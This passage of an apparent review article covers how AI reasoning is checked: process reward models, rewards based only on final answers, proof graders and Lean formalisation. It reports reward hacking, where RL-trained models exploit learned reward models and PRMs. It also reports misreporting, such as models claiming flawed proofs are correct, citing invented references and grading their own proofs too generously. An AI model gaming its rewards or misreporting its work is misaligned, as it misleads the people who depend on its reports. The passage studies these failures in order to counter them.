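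Sampling more continuations reduces the mistake in the Olympiad example but makes the one in the calendar example more common. If a model recovers from a false step 10% of the time, the hard label marks that step as good 34% of the time with N = 4 and 57% of the time with N = 8. Wang and colleagues saw a similar effect when they hand-labeled 160 steps from grade-school problems. With a 70-billion-parameter model writing the continuations, 86% of the hard labels were right at N = 4, and accuracy fell at larger N.

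### Good at choosing answers

Wang and colleagues labeled about 440,000 solutions this way and trained PRMs on the hard labels. For each of 500 MATH problems, a PRM chose the best of 256 solutions by a Llama 2 model, and its choice was correct 44.5% of the time. An ORM scored 40.4% and a majority vote 39.4%. They also used a PRM to give a reward after every step in RL. This raised Mistral 7B's accuracy on MATH from 28.6% to 33.0%, compared with 31.3% when an ORM supplied the reward.

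On MATH, training on the automatic labels even worked better than training on PRM800K's human labels. Wang and colleagues point out that their dataset was four times larger and that its solutions came from models like the ones they were testing, while PRM800K's came from GPT-4.

All of these tests count right answers, which is what a continuation value should predict, but they can miss a false step in a solution that ends correctly. In one example the paper presents as a success, the PRM gave such a step a high score. An arithmetic sequence starts at 18, its first six terms have the same sum as its first seven, and the problem asks for the 13th term. The solution the PRM chose gives the sum of the first six terms as 108 + 30d, where d is the difference between neighbouring terms. The correct sum is 108 + 15d, but the PRM scored this step 0.85, and the solution still reached the right answer,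 −18. Another solution gave the sum as 90 + 15d, scored 0.53 for that step and ended at the wrong answer, −8.

### Poor at locating errors

Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), of Alibaba's Qwen team, measured both skills in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*. They labeled the same 860,000 solutions in two ways, once using eight continuations per step and once having a 72-billion-parameter language model judge each step directly. They trained a 7-billion-parameter PRM on each set of labels and another on PRM800K.

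| Source of step labels | Solutions | Right answers when choosing from 8 | ProcessBench score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuations | 860,000 | 65.9% | 40.1 |
| Language model as judge | 860,000 | 65.3% | 46.5 |
| People (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 64.9% | 56.5 |

The three PRMs rank in the reverse order at locating errors, which ProcessBench tests, compared with choosing answers. Their scores differ much more at locating errors than at choosing answers, where the differences are small and none of the three beat a majority vote, which scored 66.2%. The fairest comparison is between continuations and the judge, because both labeled the same solutions.

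The PRM trained on continuations did well on easy problems. It scored 74.0 on GSM8K, where the PRM trained on human labels scored 68.2. On the harder Omni-MATH, it scored 19.8 and the human-label PRM scored 44.3. It accepted only 54% of the error-free Omni-MATH solutions, while the human-label PRM accepted 86%. This would be expected if many correct steps on hard problems had been labeled incorrect.

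Another PRM, which the team trained on Math-Shepherd's own data, had the opposite fault of missing errors. It passed 95% of the sound Omni-MATH solutions but found the first error in only 4% of the flawed ones. Among flawed solutions that still reached the correct answer, it found the error in 1.2%, compared with 28.2% for the PRM trained on human labels.

Zhang and colleagues also tried keeping only the solutions for which the continuations and the judge gave the same error location, which left about 40% of the data. A PRM trained on this smaller set was about as good at locating errors as one trained on all the judge's labels. The team used the same filter for the PRMs it released, and the 7-billion-parameter version scored 73.5 on ProcessBench. When used to choose answers, it beat a majority vote by 1.4 points.

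They also varied how many of the eight continuations had to succeed before a step counted as good. The PRM did best at both tasks when a step needed only one success. Labeling correct steps as bad therefore seems to harm training more than labeling incorrect steps as good.

The meaning of the labels also affects how to score a whole solution. Multiplying step scores makes sense if each is the probability that the step is correct. But suppose that as a model works through a hard problem, its continuation value rises from 0.2 to 0.5, 0.9 and finally 1. The product is 0.09, although the solution is certain to be right. Zhang and colleagues found that for PRMs trained on continuations, the last step's score alone worked better than the product or the minimum.

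Four process reward models from other developers gave their lowest score to the final step, which usually contains the answer, in more than 40% of solutions. Zhang and colleagues conclude that tuning these models to choose right answers had made them work more like outcome reward models.

### DeepSeek-R1 and rewards for answers alone

The Chinese company DeepSeek published *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) in the same month. It describes two reasoning models, R1-Zero and R1, which DeepSeek trained on maths, code and logic problems without a PRM. The training method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), has the model write a group of solutions to each problem, 16 in this case. A program checks the final answers. Each solution then gets an advantage, which compares its reward r with the rest of the group:

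advantage = (r − group average) / group standard deviation

Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are right, and each right answer earns 1 while each wrong one earns 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so right solutions get an advantage of about +1.73 and wrong ones about −0.58. Training makes every token in a solution more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. It therefore reinforces a false line in a solution with the right answer as much as it reinforces the true lines.

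R1-Zero's accuracy on the AIME 2024 competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during this training. Its traces became longer, and it began to check its work and try other approaches, although it was not directly rewarded for any of this. It also mixed English and Chinese within a trace. For R1, DeepSeek added a reward for keeping to one language, which slightly lowered performance.

DeepSeek found that models in large-scale RL learn to exploit any neural reward model, and that retraining the reward model takes a lot of compute and complicates the process. This was its stated reason for avoiding PRMs, and it applies to ORMs too. A program that compares the final answer with the correct one is much harder to exploit. For general tasks with no answer to check, DeepSeek used learned reward models, but it limited the preference-based rewards to the last 400 of 1,700 training steps because longer use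 could lead to reward hacking.

Rewarding answers also avoids having to define and judge steps, both of which are hard. Paragraph breaks don't reliably mark steps, and a model in training controls where it puts them. The Qwen team's two automatic judges disagreed about most of the team's solutions.

*VeriGate*, by Agrawal, Liu and Huang, shows how poorly a PRM can work as the only reward. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct to maximise the product of a PRM's step scores. The model's accuracy on GSM8K was 31.2%, compared with 71.1% after training on final answers. In a separate check, its solutions averaged 0.51 under the PRM used in training but only 0.03 under Math-Shepherd's PRM, so it had learned to score well under one particular PRM. A 7-billion-parameter model trained the same way was only slightly worse than one trained on final answers.

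Other researchers have had more success with a learned checker. In *ScalePRM*, Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025) had a language model check each solution 16 times without the known answer, and labeled each step by majority vote. Giving the checker the answer made the resulting PRM slightly worse, lowering its ProcessBench score from 67.5 to 66.4. They found that the checker then tended to accept flawed steps when the solution's final answer was right and reject sound steps when it was wrong.

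A PRM that explains its verdicts then served as the reward for training Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The model averaged 47.4% on six maths tests, compared with 43.9% after training on known answers. On two of the tests, the 2024 and 2025 AIME, the difference was one problem out of 30 each. The reward was a single yes-or-no verdict on the whole solution, so the result supports checking the steps before giving a verdict but doesn't show that each step needs its own reward. The model exploited the PRM in several ways that the researchers had to counter, and the reward required a strict answer format.

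### What the theory proves

The theorem in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* supports rewarding only final answers, but under assumptions that are hard to meet in written reasoning. Jia and colleagues suppose that each of a solution's H steps has a true reward. The learner receives every step's reward under step feedback, but only their sum under outcome feedback. With outcome feedback, it picks from a set of possible reward functions the one whose step rewards add up most closely to the observed totals. It can then use that function to fill in the missing step rewards and train as if people had supplied them.

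With n solutions to learn from, the error in the estimated average reward of any model is at most a constant times

H^(3/2) × √(C × log(|R| / δ) / n)

Here |R| is the number of reward functions considered, and δ is the chance that the guarantee fails. C, which measures coverage, is the largest ratio of how often the new model takes a given step in a given state to how often the model that produced the data did.

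Suppose a task has 20 steps with two options each, the choices in the training data are random, and the new model always takes the first option. If earlier choices don't affect the later states, the new model takes any given step at most twice as often as it appears in the data, so C = 2. But the model produces its full sequence of 20 choices 2²⁰ (about a million) times as often as that sequence appears in the data. Because C is defined over individual steps, the theorem requires only enough data to cover those steps, while a simpler analysis would require enough to cover whole sequences.

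For a language model, though, the state is normally all the text so far. Two traces that differ in step 1 are therefore still in different states at step 20, and only one sequence of choices leads to each state. C is then also about a million, and the advantage disappears unless different texts can count as the same state.

The theorem also assumes that the true reward function is in the set the learner considers and that the outcome equals the sum of the step rewards. If the aim is to reward sound steps, a flawed trace with a correct answer violates the second condition, because it gets full marks for its final answer even though one step deserved none.

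The guarantee covers total reward, and many ways of dividing reward among steps can produce the same totals. It therefore concerns how well a model can learn to solve problems from outcomes, and doesn't establish whether the learned step rewards would identify the first error.

Jia and colleagues also examine which quantity should serve as a step reward. In the notation of the repair experiments, Q(h, a) is the continuation value after step a, which Math-Shepherd's soft labels estimate. The advantage of a step is the change it makes:

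A(h, a) = Q(h, a) − V(h)

Advantages can provably serve as step rewards without changing which behaviour is best, while rewarding Q, the continuation value, can favour worse behaviour. For example, it could encourage padding. If a model receives the continuation value as a reward after every step and that value stays at 0.9, ten steps earn 9 points and three steps earn 2.7. Rewarding changes in value instead gives a total equal to the final result minus the starting value, however many steps there are.

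In the calendar problem, the changes at steps 2 to 5 are −20, −50, −5 and −15 points. Step 3, the decisive step, gets the largest penalty, and the false claim at step 2 gets a smaller one. These penalties may be sensible for training a solver, but they would mislead someone looking for the first error.

*AutoPSV* (2024) uses such changes to create step labels. It proves that an optimally trained ORM's score partway through a solution estimates the chance of a correct final answer. It then looks for the first step where the score falls by more than a set proportion. In the calendar problem, a low threshold would mark step 2, and a higher one would mark step 3.

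### Learning to check steps from verdicts on whole solutions

Several methods from 2026 get step-level information without human step labels. One is TIPS (Thinking-Induced Process Supervision), by Fan and colleagues, which rewards a checker only for its verdict on the whole solution. TIPS scored 77.7 on ProcessBench after training on 3,200 solutions, while AutoPSV, starting from the same 4-billion-parameter model, scored 45.3 after training on 197,000.

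GRPO gives the checker's whole response one advantage, so a correct overall verdict also reinforces the written analysis and the step verdicts that come before it. When Fan and colleagues had the same model give its verdicts without a written analysis, training raised its ProcessBench score by only 0.7 points, compared with 13.9 with the analysis.

They also derive a lower bound on the information, in bits, that the analysis carries about which steps are correct. It is at least

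U − E − L

U is the uncertainty about the outcome before the analysis, E is the uncertainty corresponding to the checker's error rate, and L is the uncertainty about the outcome that would remain if we knew which steps were correct. Suppose two outcomes are equally likely before the analysis (U = 1 bit), the checker is wrong 10% of the time (E = 0.47 bits), and L is 0.1 bits. The analysis must then provide at least 1 − 0.47 − 0.1 = 0.43 bits of information about the steps.

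The bound is at most 1 bit, because the outcome is either right or wrong. A checker could meet it by knowing only that some step is wrong, whereas identifying the wrong step among ten equally likely ones takes 3.3 bits. So the bound helps explain why checking might improve, but it doesn't guarantee that the checker will find the step with the error.

In one experiment, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct quickly got better at judging whether whole solutions were correct, but its ProcessBench score peaked early in training and then fell. Fan and colleagues suspect that it learned a shortcut for predicting whether a solution was wrong without locating the error. A related model with more training in long reasoning improved on both measures. Gains were smaller for agents, where the share of first errors found rose 2.5 to 5.4 points with TIPS. An agent may fail because it never took a necessary action, which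 leaves no wrong step to find.

### Step scores when every answer is wrong

Rewards give GRPO no training signal when all the solutions in a group have the same result, because every advantage is then zero. If a model solves a problem 5% of the time, all eight solutions in a group will be wrong about 66% of the time. In the VeriGate experiments, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct failed every attempt on 41.7% of MATH training problems at the start and on 39.3% after one pass through the data.

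VeriGate uses a process reward model (PRM) only when every answer in a group is wrong. It gives each step the sum of the PRM's scores for that step and all later ones, then compares this sum with those of the other steps in the group. A step therefore gets more credit if the PRM scores the steps after it highly. If a group has both right and wrong answers, VeriGate applies ordinary GRPO.

The paper reports average relative gains over GRPO, across six tests, of about 20% for its 1.5-billion-parameter model and 12% for its 7-billion-parameter model. Average accuracy rose by about 3.0 and 1.6 percentage points, respectively. The table shows what contributed to the smaller model's result.

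| Reward in training | Average accuracy on six tests |
|---|---|
| Final answers (GRPO) | 24.8% |
| Final answers (Dr. GRPO, a corrected version) | 26.6% |
| Product of PRM scores, always | 10.0% |
| VeriGate's step credit, always | 21.7% |
| Final answers, with the product of PRM scores if all are wrong | 26.7% |
| Final answers, with VeriGate's step credit if all are wrong | 27.8% |

Giving the answer check priority made the most difference. Crediting individual steps, instead of giving the whole solution a single PRM score, then added about one point. VeriGate's lead over Dr. GRPO, which uses no PRM, is also only about one point.

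Because VeriGate compares solutions within a group, a habit that raises every score equally earns no extra credit. But the credit is a sum, so the early steps of a longer solution can still get more credit, much as in the padding example.

### Going back to the model's own first error

*Credit Assignment with Resets in Language Model Reasoning* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) presents Self-Reset Policy Optimization (SRPO), a method that uses no PRM. The model first attempts a problem in separate, numbered thoughts. If the attempt fails, the model rereads it and identifies its first wrong thought. SRPO cuts the attempt before that thought and has the model continue from there four times. It then compares the four final answers and trains the model only on the new text. Because all four continuations share the same opening, any difference between their answers must come from the text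 after the cut. The rest of the batch is four ordinary attempts from the beginning.

Suppose a clearly better next step exists at a share p of positions. Samanta and colleagues prove that, for a single update, knowing exactly which positions these are and restarting from them cuts the number of samples needed by a factor of 1/p² and raises the guaranteed improvement by a factor of about 1/p. If p is 0.1, that means 100 times fewer samples and about 10 times the guaranteed improvement.

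Qwen2.5-14B and OLMo-3-7B were trained on 400 Olympiad-style problems and tested on ten sets of questions in maths, science and general reasoning. SRPO was the best method on seven sets for Qwen2.5-14B and on six for OLMo-3-7B. Restarting at random points instead did about as well as ordinary GRPO, which suggests that the choice of restart point matters.

The gains were uneven. On the kind of problem used in training, Qwen2.5-14B scored 25.5% with SRPO, 25.0% with GRPO and 26.0% before training with either method. The model's largest gains came on science questions, where results varied widely between runs. In physics, SRPO averaged 45.5% with a standard deviation of 11.8 points over three runs. In a separate coding experiment, SRPO reached the same pass rates as GRPO two to three times faster, though the researchers trained and tested on the same problems, holding back only some of the automatic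 tests.

The coding experiment also used Claude Opus 4.5 to mark where each failed attempt first went wrong. About half of SRPO's restarts came at or before that point, and the rest came after it and so kept the error. At least one of the four continuations succeeded in 28.7% of cases where the restart dropped the error and 16.3% of cases where it kept the error. Some of this difference may arise because errors are easier to find in easier problems. An earlier restart also discards more of the failed attempt, which helped in the repair experiments on science questions even when nobody corrected the error.

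## Proofs, where there is no final answer to check

Most of the training methods so far rely on a known final answer. A proof problem gives the conclusion in advance and asks for an argument, so good and bad attempts all end with the same statement, and a program that compared only last lines would pass them all. Since a true statement can have an invalid proof, a grader has to judge the reasoning itself.

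Checking a proof usually takes an expert. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) presents the company's model's attempts at ten research-level proof problems and notes that correctness is hard to establish without expert review. Two options that take less expert time are to train a model to grade proofs and to rewrite a proof in a formal language so that a computer can check it.

### Good at answers, bad at proofs

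Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025), in *Proof or Bluff?*, measured the gap between the two skills in early 2025. They gave 11 reasoning models the six problems of that year's USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO), which require full proofs. Each model tried every problem four times. Two human experts with olympiad experience graded the attempts at each problem from 0 to 7, so a perfect total across the six problems was 42.

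The researchers also gave three of the models the marking scheme and a correct solution, and had them grade the proofs. The table shows average totals for six of the 11 models.

| Model that wrote the proofs | Human graders | Claude 3.7 as grader | o3-mini as grader | o4-mini as grader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (May 2025 version) | 12.6 | 15.2 | 18.4 | 12.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10.3 | 19.3 | 19.6 | 13.8 |
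| DeepSeek-R1 (original) | 2.0 | 14.9 | 19.3 | 6.4 |
| Claude 3.7 | 1.5 | 18.4 | 19.0 | 2.0 |
| o1-pro | 1.2 | 21.0 | 19.3 | 12.8 |
| o3-mini | 0.9 | 17.1 | 19.5 | 11.1 |

The best model earned 30% of the points. Seven of the 11 models earned less than 5%, and only one of the 168 attempts by those seven got full marks. By then, leading models did about as well as top human contestants in competitions that mark only the final answer.

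The graders recorded the type of the first error in each failed proof. Faulty logic was the most common. In one attempt, Claude 3.7 proved a claim for a single index and then treated it as proved for all of them. Other proofs relied on an unstated assumption. In one, o3-mini assumed that a point lay outside a certain circle. Others followed a hopeless strategy from the start. o3-mini also often called a crucial step "trivial" and skipped it. Calculation errors were less of a problem, except for the original DeepSeek-R1, so a program that only rechecks arithmetic would have missed most of these failures.

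Petrov and colleagues link some of the failures to training on final answers. Models often tested a few small cases and generalized from them, which is a decent way to guess an answer but not a proof. In one problem, the task was to find every positive whole number k with a certain property. QwQ worked out that all even numbers qualify, then gave its final answer as 2, apparently to fit an expected single-number format. These are plausible effects of answer-only training, but the study didn't compare models trained in different ways.

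The models also never reported failure, except in two attempts where o3 stated that it had no rigorous solution. Gemini 2.5 Pro's invented references made its weak proofs look stronger, and all four of its attempts at the last problem cited works that the graders could not find.

Two of the model graders gave bad proofs too much credit. o3-mini gave its own proofs 19.5 points on average, about 22 times the human score. o4-mini was much closer to the human graders overall, but it overrated the four OpenAI models by about 8.5 points and the other seven models by about 2.8. Using such graders as a reward in 2025 would have rewarded models for writing convincing bad proofs.

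### Training a grader and then a prover

Later that year DeepSeek trained a grader good enough to use as a reward. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes a system with three parts, all built on the same language model.

The first is a verifier. The team collected 17,503 problems from an online archive of maths contests, had a model write proofs, and asked mathematical experts to score a sample. A complete and rigorous proof gets 1, a sound one with small errors or omissions gets 0.5, and a fundamentally flawed one gets 0. The verifier reads a problem and a proof, writes a list of flaws and gives a score. In training it earns

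1 − |its score − the expert's score|.

A verifier could earn the full reward here by correctly scoring a proof 0 and reporting flaws that don't exist. Shao and colleagues therefore had experts grade the verifier's written analyses as well, and trained a meta-verifier to judge whether the reported flaws exist and justify the score. They then multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's rating. The average rating of the analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the verifier's proof scores remained equally accurate. Those ratings came from the meta-verifier used in training, so an independent test would be better evidence.

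The last part is the generator, which writes the proofs. Rewarding it with the verifier's score alone left an old problem in place: asked to assess its own proof, it tended to call the proof correct even when the verifier could easily see the flaws. So the generator now has to follow each proof with a self-assessment in the verifier's format, and its reward is

0.76 × P + 0.24 × (1 − |S − P|) × M

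P is the verifier's score for the proof, S is the generator's score for its own proof, and M is the meta-verifier's rating of that self-assessment. A badly formatted response gets no reward. If M is 1, the rewards are as follows.

| Verifier's score (P) | Generator's own score (S) | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.76 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.00 |

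A generator that has failed gets a higher reward for reporting the failure only if the verifier is likely to catch it. Suppose the verifier gives a worthless proof 0 if it catches the flaw and 1 if it misses it. By the formula, claiming the proof is correct then earns more reward than reporting the flaw when the verifier misses the flaw more than half the time.

The verifier therefore has to improve as the generator does. For new proofs, Shao and colleagues ran the verifier many times and had the meta-verifier vote on every analysis that reported a flaw. If enough confirmed analyses agreed on the lowest score, the proof got that score. If the meta-verifier confirmed none of the reported flaws, the proof got 1. They discarded unclear cases or sent them to experts. In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced human labels completely. Shao and colleagues say the automated labels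 agreed well with expert judgment, but give no figure.

Repeated checking works well for flaws that the verifier sometimes detects. If it detects a flaw 20% of the time, 64 independent checks would all miss it less than once in a million. But 64 checks are no better than one if the verifier never detects the flaw. For example, a verifier that always treated 91 as prime would pass the calendar solution every time.

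For hard contest problems, the team started with 64 proofs and 64 checks of each, then had the model revise the best proofs for up to 16 rounds, stopping early if one passed all 64 checks. Experts graded the results. The model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an American undergraduate contest on which the best human score was 90. The proofs of fully solved problems had passed all 64 checks. On the other problems, the model usually identified the real flaws in its own proofs, which the models in the USAMO study had almost never done.

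The verifier gives each proof one score and doesn't label individual steps, much like the TIPS checkers, which learned from verdicts on whole solutions. Here, though, a meta-verifier also checks the reasons for the score. Shao and colleagues didn't measure how often the verifier finds the first error, so their results show that it judges whole proofs well, but not whether it locates mistakes well.

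### Do small graders work?

A search that checks each of 64 proofs 64 times takes a lot of compute, so it would help if a small model could do the checking. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (Naik, Shabadi et al., 2026) compared GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro with four open models of 20 billion to 122 billion parameters. The models judged human-graded olympiad proofs without a reference solution or marking scheme.

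The main measure is balanced accuracy, the average of the share of correct proofs a model accepts and the share of flawed proofs it rejects. Averaged over three prompts, it ranged from 76.6% for Qwen3.5-35B to 87.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Naik and colleagues also measured consistency by asking for each verdict three times and counting how often all three agreed. The gap was larger on this measure, with the small models trailing by as much as 25%.

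Small models were less accurate than large ones almost entirely because they accepted more flawed proofs. On average, they accepted flawed proofs 13.3 points more often but rejected correct proofs only 1.1 points more often. Sometimes the small model repeated the faulty argument and endorsed it. In other cases, it filled a gap in the proof with its own argument and then gave the proof credit for it.

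One of the three prompts was stricter and demanded a step-by-step evaluation. Every model did worse with this prompt, mostly because they rejected correct proofs. GPT-5.2's balanced accuracy fell by 27.3%. Naik and colleagues suspect that a model judging one step at a time misses the wider structure that justifies an odd-looking step. GPRM's developers found something similar when they hid the later steps from their checker.

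The researchers then had a coding agent, Claude Code, search for prompts that would help the open model GPT-OSS-120B find the errors in 140 flawed proofs. The agent arrived at 12 prompts. One, called First Error Finder, tells the model to read from the beginning, test each claim against the steps before it and stop at the first one that fails. Another, Proof Repair, tells the model to try to fix the proof and to reject it if it needed fixing, so the habit of filling in gaps helps to identify flawed proofs.

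At least one of the 12 prompts led the model to the right error in all but 3 of the 140 flawed proofs (the paper's introduction says 5). No single prompt came close to that total of 137, and the harshest, Extreme Skeptic, found 108. The total combines the results of all 12 prompts, so we can't tell from it how much First Error Finder contributed. The reference errors came from a model, GPT-5 Mini, and the researchers inspected only 15 of its annotations.

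The grader must also accept correct proofs. Some of these prompts rejected up to 37.3% of them, so a rule that failed a proof after any single objection would reject many correct ones. The final version makes 12 calls and accepts a proof if at least eight approve it. Five calls use the same general grading prompt, and the other seven use specialised prompts, including one that again asks for the first incorrect or unjustified step.

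On one of the three datasets, this raised Qwen3.5-35B's balanced accuracy from 75.5% to 85.2% and its consistency from 76.8% to 92.0%, about the same as the large models. Searching for the first error seems to work best as one vote among several. Even then, about one verdict in seven is wrong. That error rate may be acceptable for ranking attempts, but not for deciding whether a proof of a famous conjecture is correct.

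### How Lean checks every inference

To check proofs, mathematicians increasingly use Lean, a programming language for writing mathematical statements and proofs. Its core is a small program called the kernel, which accepts a statement as proved only if every inference applies one of a fixed set of rules to an axiom, a definition or something already proved. Users write larger steps, which other software expands into steps the kernel can check. They can leave a gap with the keyword "sorry", but Lean records that the result depends on it.

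Lean would reject step 2 of the cosine solution from ProcessBench, however plausible it sounded, because the step uses a false rule that the model could not prove. The error would be caught where it occurs and could not spread to later steps. But a rejection shows only that the given proof failed, since Lean also rejects true claims with bad or incomplete proofs.

Until recently, formalising proofs was too laborious for most research. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* describes how that changed in 2026. In September, Anthropic's agents formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, using about 13 million lines of code, and by November the company could do it in 30 hours. When the startup Axiom Math formalised the classification of finite simple groups, whose proof fills tens of thousands of pages, it found 96 errors in 47 published papers. All were minor and correctable, but human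 reviewers had missed them.

A formal version can now follow soon after a proof, as it did with OpenAI's proof of the local smoothing conjecture. The mathematician Christopher Sogge proposed the conjecture in 1991. Roughly, it says that waves can focus very sharply only for brief moments, so at a typical time the focusing is much milder than in the worst case. People had already proved it in two dimensions. OpenAI's model proved it in every dimension on 18 October 2026, and a Lean version followed the next day, according to 杨 (2026), in *OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破，涉及数学猜想、计算机算法及千禧年难题*, a report on the Chinese news site DoNews.

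OpenAI released both versions. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* calls the written manuscripts "raw research data" and describes asking outside experts to organise their study. Those experts don't need to check whether a theorem is true if it has a Lean proof and the formal statement matches the conjecture.

### Does the formal statement mean the same thing?

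The kernel cannot check that, because the informal statement is not part of its input. A person has to read the formal statement and every definition it uses. For local smoothing, this includes how the code defines a wave and measures its size. This is far less reading than the proof, but a small slip can matter.

A simplified version of an example in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) defines n as the smallest whole number, counting from 0, that is not a sum of two whole numbers, and r as 1/(n + 1). No such n exists, since every whole number is itself plus 0. But Lean's standard function for the smallest member of a set of whole numbers returns 0 when the set is empty, so the code sets n = 0 and r = 1 without an error. Lean then accepts a valid proof that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1, even though the r in the original text doesn't exist.

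Mistakes of this kind have occurred on a large scale. In spring 2026, Meta announced that it had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean, and reported formalising 56% of the target statements in one of the books. Bastounis and colleagues recount that a Lean user who went through these statements could not find one without a fatal error. Meta had checked that the translations were faithful mostly by using other AI models. Experts have been satisfied with the later work by Anthropic and Axiom.

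### When Lean checks a different proof

A Lean proof may use a different argument from the written proof even if both prove the same statement. Bastounis and colleagues asked ChatGPT, running GPT-6 Astra, to turn a flawed written proof into Lean. The proof's claim, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1, is true. But the written proof factored the expression incorrectly as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which equals −1 at x = 0, where the original equals 1. The model used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and Lean accepted the result. Someone who saw only that Lean had accepted the proof would trust a written argument whose first line is false.

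This is because the model usually revises its code until Lean accepts a proof of the target statement, and nothing checks the code against the original argument. If that argument contains an error, the model has to depart from it to get a proof that Lean accepts.

They then looked at a real case, OpenAI's September 2026 proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can blow up in finite time. Scientific American had reported that certification in Lean all but guarantees the proof's correctness. Bastounis and colleagues found two places where the written paper and the Lean code part ways:

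- One written lemma bounds the first m derivatives of a function by using m + 4 derivatives of another. The closest Lean result needs m + 5, so it is weaker and doesn't establish the bound in the paper.
- A later estimate, concerning the fluid's pressure, has a different bound in Lean and a substantially different derivation.

They point out that Lean has not checked these parts of the paper. They accept that the Lean code proves the theorem, and they don't claim that either written passage is wrong. But a mathematician who reuses the stronger lemma could spread an undetected error from this paper into new work.

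They also prove that no program can resolve every ambiguity a faithful translator might meet. The proof uses definitions like that of n above, where deciding whether the object exists can be harder than any problem a computer can solve. This limit applies to handling all possible texts, and gives little indication of how often translation fails on ordinary proofs. The two Navier–Stokes examples can't establish that rate either, because the researchers found them by looking for mismatches.

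A more recent case has a much wider gap. In December 2026 OpenAI released six papers on the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, which says that any space with the topology of a four-dimensional sphere also has its smooth structure. A Lean proof establishes that the conjecture is false by giving one counterexample. But GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) explains that the lead paper relies on Khovanov homology, while the Lean proof uses a different method based on counting monopoles. The Lean proof also does not cover the papers' further claim that there are infinitely many such counterexamples.

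For the lead paper, the Lean proof therefore works like an answer key. It confirms the conclusion but doesn't check the paper's steps, so the paper's argument could still be flawed even though its conclusion is correct. Kim Morrison, who helped develop the theory behind the Khovanov argument, similarly writes in *The smooth 4d Poincaré conjecture is apparently false!* (2026) that without a Lean version, "maybe it is nonsense!" Morrison has started a public project to write one, with a blueprint that breaks the argument into parts for people and their AI models to formalise.

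## Physics solutions checked with and without the answer

A checker with a trusted answer can see whether a solution reaches the right result. A wrong result could help the checker judge the reasoning by giving it a reason to look harder for a mistake, but a right result might make it less careful. Yeadon and colleagues, in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, tested both possibilities on physics problems.

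### The solutions, the critics and the labels

The test set has 79 text-only physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, each with one exact answer that takes several steps of reasoning to reach. The team removed ambiguous and ill-posed questions. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each solved every question once, in numbered steps, which gave 237 traces. All the errors in the traces are the models' own.

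Eight other language models, or in one case the same model, then served as critics. They ranged from Qwen3-32B to Anthropic's much stronger Claude Fable 5, and included Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each critic had to decide whether a trace contained an error and, if so, name the first false step. The team varied what the critic could see:

- **Blind:** the problem and the whole trace, without the answer.
- **Hint:** the correct answer as well, but described as unverified.
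- **Certified:** the correct answer, described as known to be correct, with a warning that a right answer does not guarantee sound reasoning.
- **Revised:** the critic's own blind verdict, followed by the certified answer and a chance to change the verdict. In a control condition, the critic could reconsider without seeing the answer.
- **One step at a time:** the trace up to the current step, without the answer or any later steps.

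Physicists labeled 174 of the 237 traces. Separately, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 debated where the first error occurred in every trace. The lead author then combined the two sets of labels, settling disagreements without seeing whether a label came from a person or a model.

These labels are least reliable on where the first error occurs. In a pilot with six annotators and 18 traces, pairs of annotators agreed 86% of the time on whether a trace contained an error, but only 43% of the time on the exact step. In the main study, the physicists and the models chose the same step in 51% of the traces where both named one, compared with about 15% expected by chance. GPT-5.5 had also written a third of the traces it helped to label. The results are therefore more reliable on whether critics noticed an error than on whether they found the right step.

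In the final labels, 130 traces have a right answer and no error, 24 have a right answer and at least one error, and 83 have a wrong answer.

### What the answer added

The main measure is balanced accuracy, which Naik and colleagues also used for proof graders. Averaged over the eight critics, it rose from 63.7% in the blind condition to 71.2% with the hint and 79.6% with the certified answer. With the certified answer, the critics flagged 83.6% of the flawed traces, up from 61.9% in the blind condition, and passed 75.7% of the sound ones, up from 65.5%.

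A program that only compared final answers would score 88.8% on the same traces. It would catch all 83 traces with wrong answers, pass all 130 sound ones and miss the 24 flawed traces with correct answers. Without the answer, the best critic, Fable 5, scored 84.4%. A critic given the answer can therefore score high on this measure without checking any reasoning.

The gain came almost entirely from traces with wrong answers, where critics can detect a flaw by comparing the trace's answer with the certified one. On these traces, giving critics the certified answer raised recall, the share of flawed traces they flagged, by 29.9 points. On flawed traces with correct answers, recall changed by −8.3 points (95% confidence interval −19.6 to +3.0). This is no evidence of an improvement, and the true effect could be a moderate decline.

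Without the certified answer, Qwen3-32B was close to guessing, with a balanced accuracy of 52.8%. When both had the answer, Qwen3-32B flagged 96.2% of the traces with wrong answers, nearly matching the strongest critic, Fable 5, which flagged 98.8%.

Among traces with right answers, average balanced accuracy hardly changed, rising from 58.6% to 59.7%. The critics passed more of these traces whether or not they contained an error. Some of this shift is reasonable, because errors occur in only 24 of the 154 traces with right answers (16%), compared with 107 of all 237 traces (45%). A critic that learns the answer is right should be less likely to flag an error. But an overseer who has the answer can check it against the trace's answer with a short program, and needs the critic to find the errors that this check misses.

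### Certifying the wrong answer

Traces with right answers differ from traces with wrong answers in other ways, so the team also tested seven of the critics while keeping each trace the same and changing only the certified answer.

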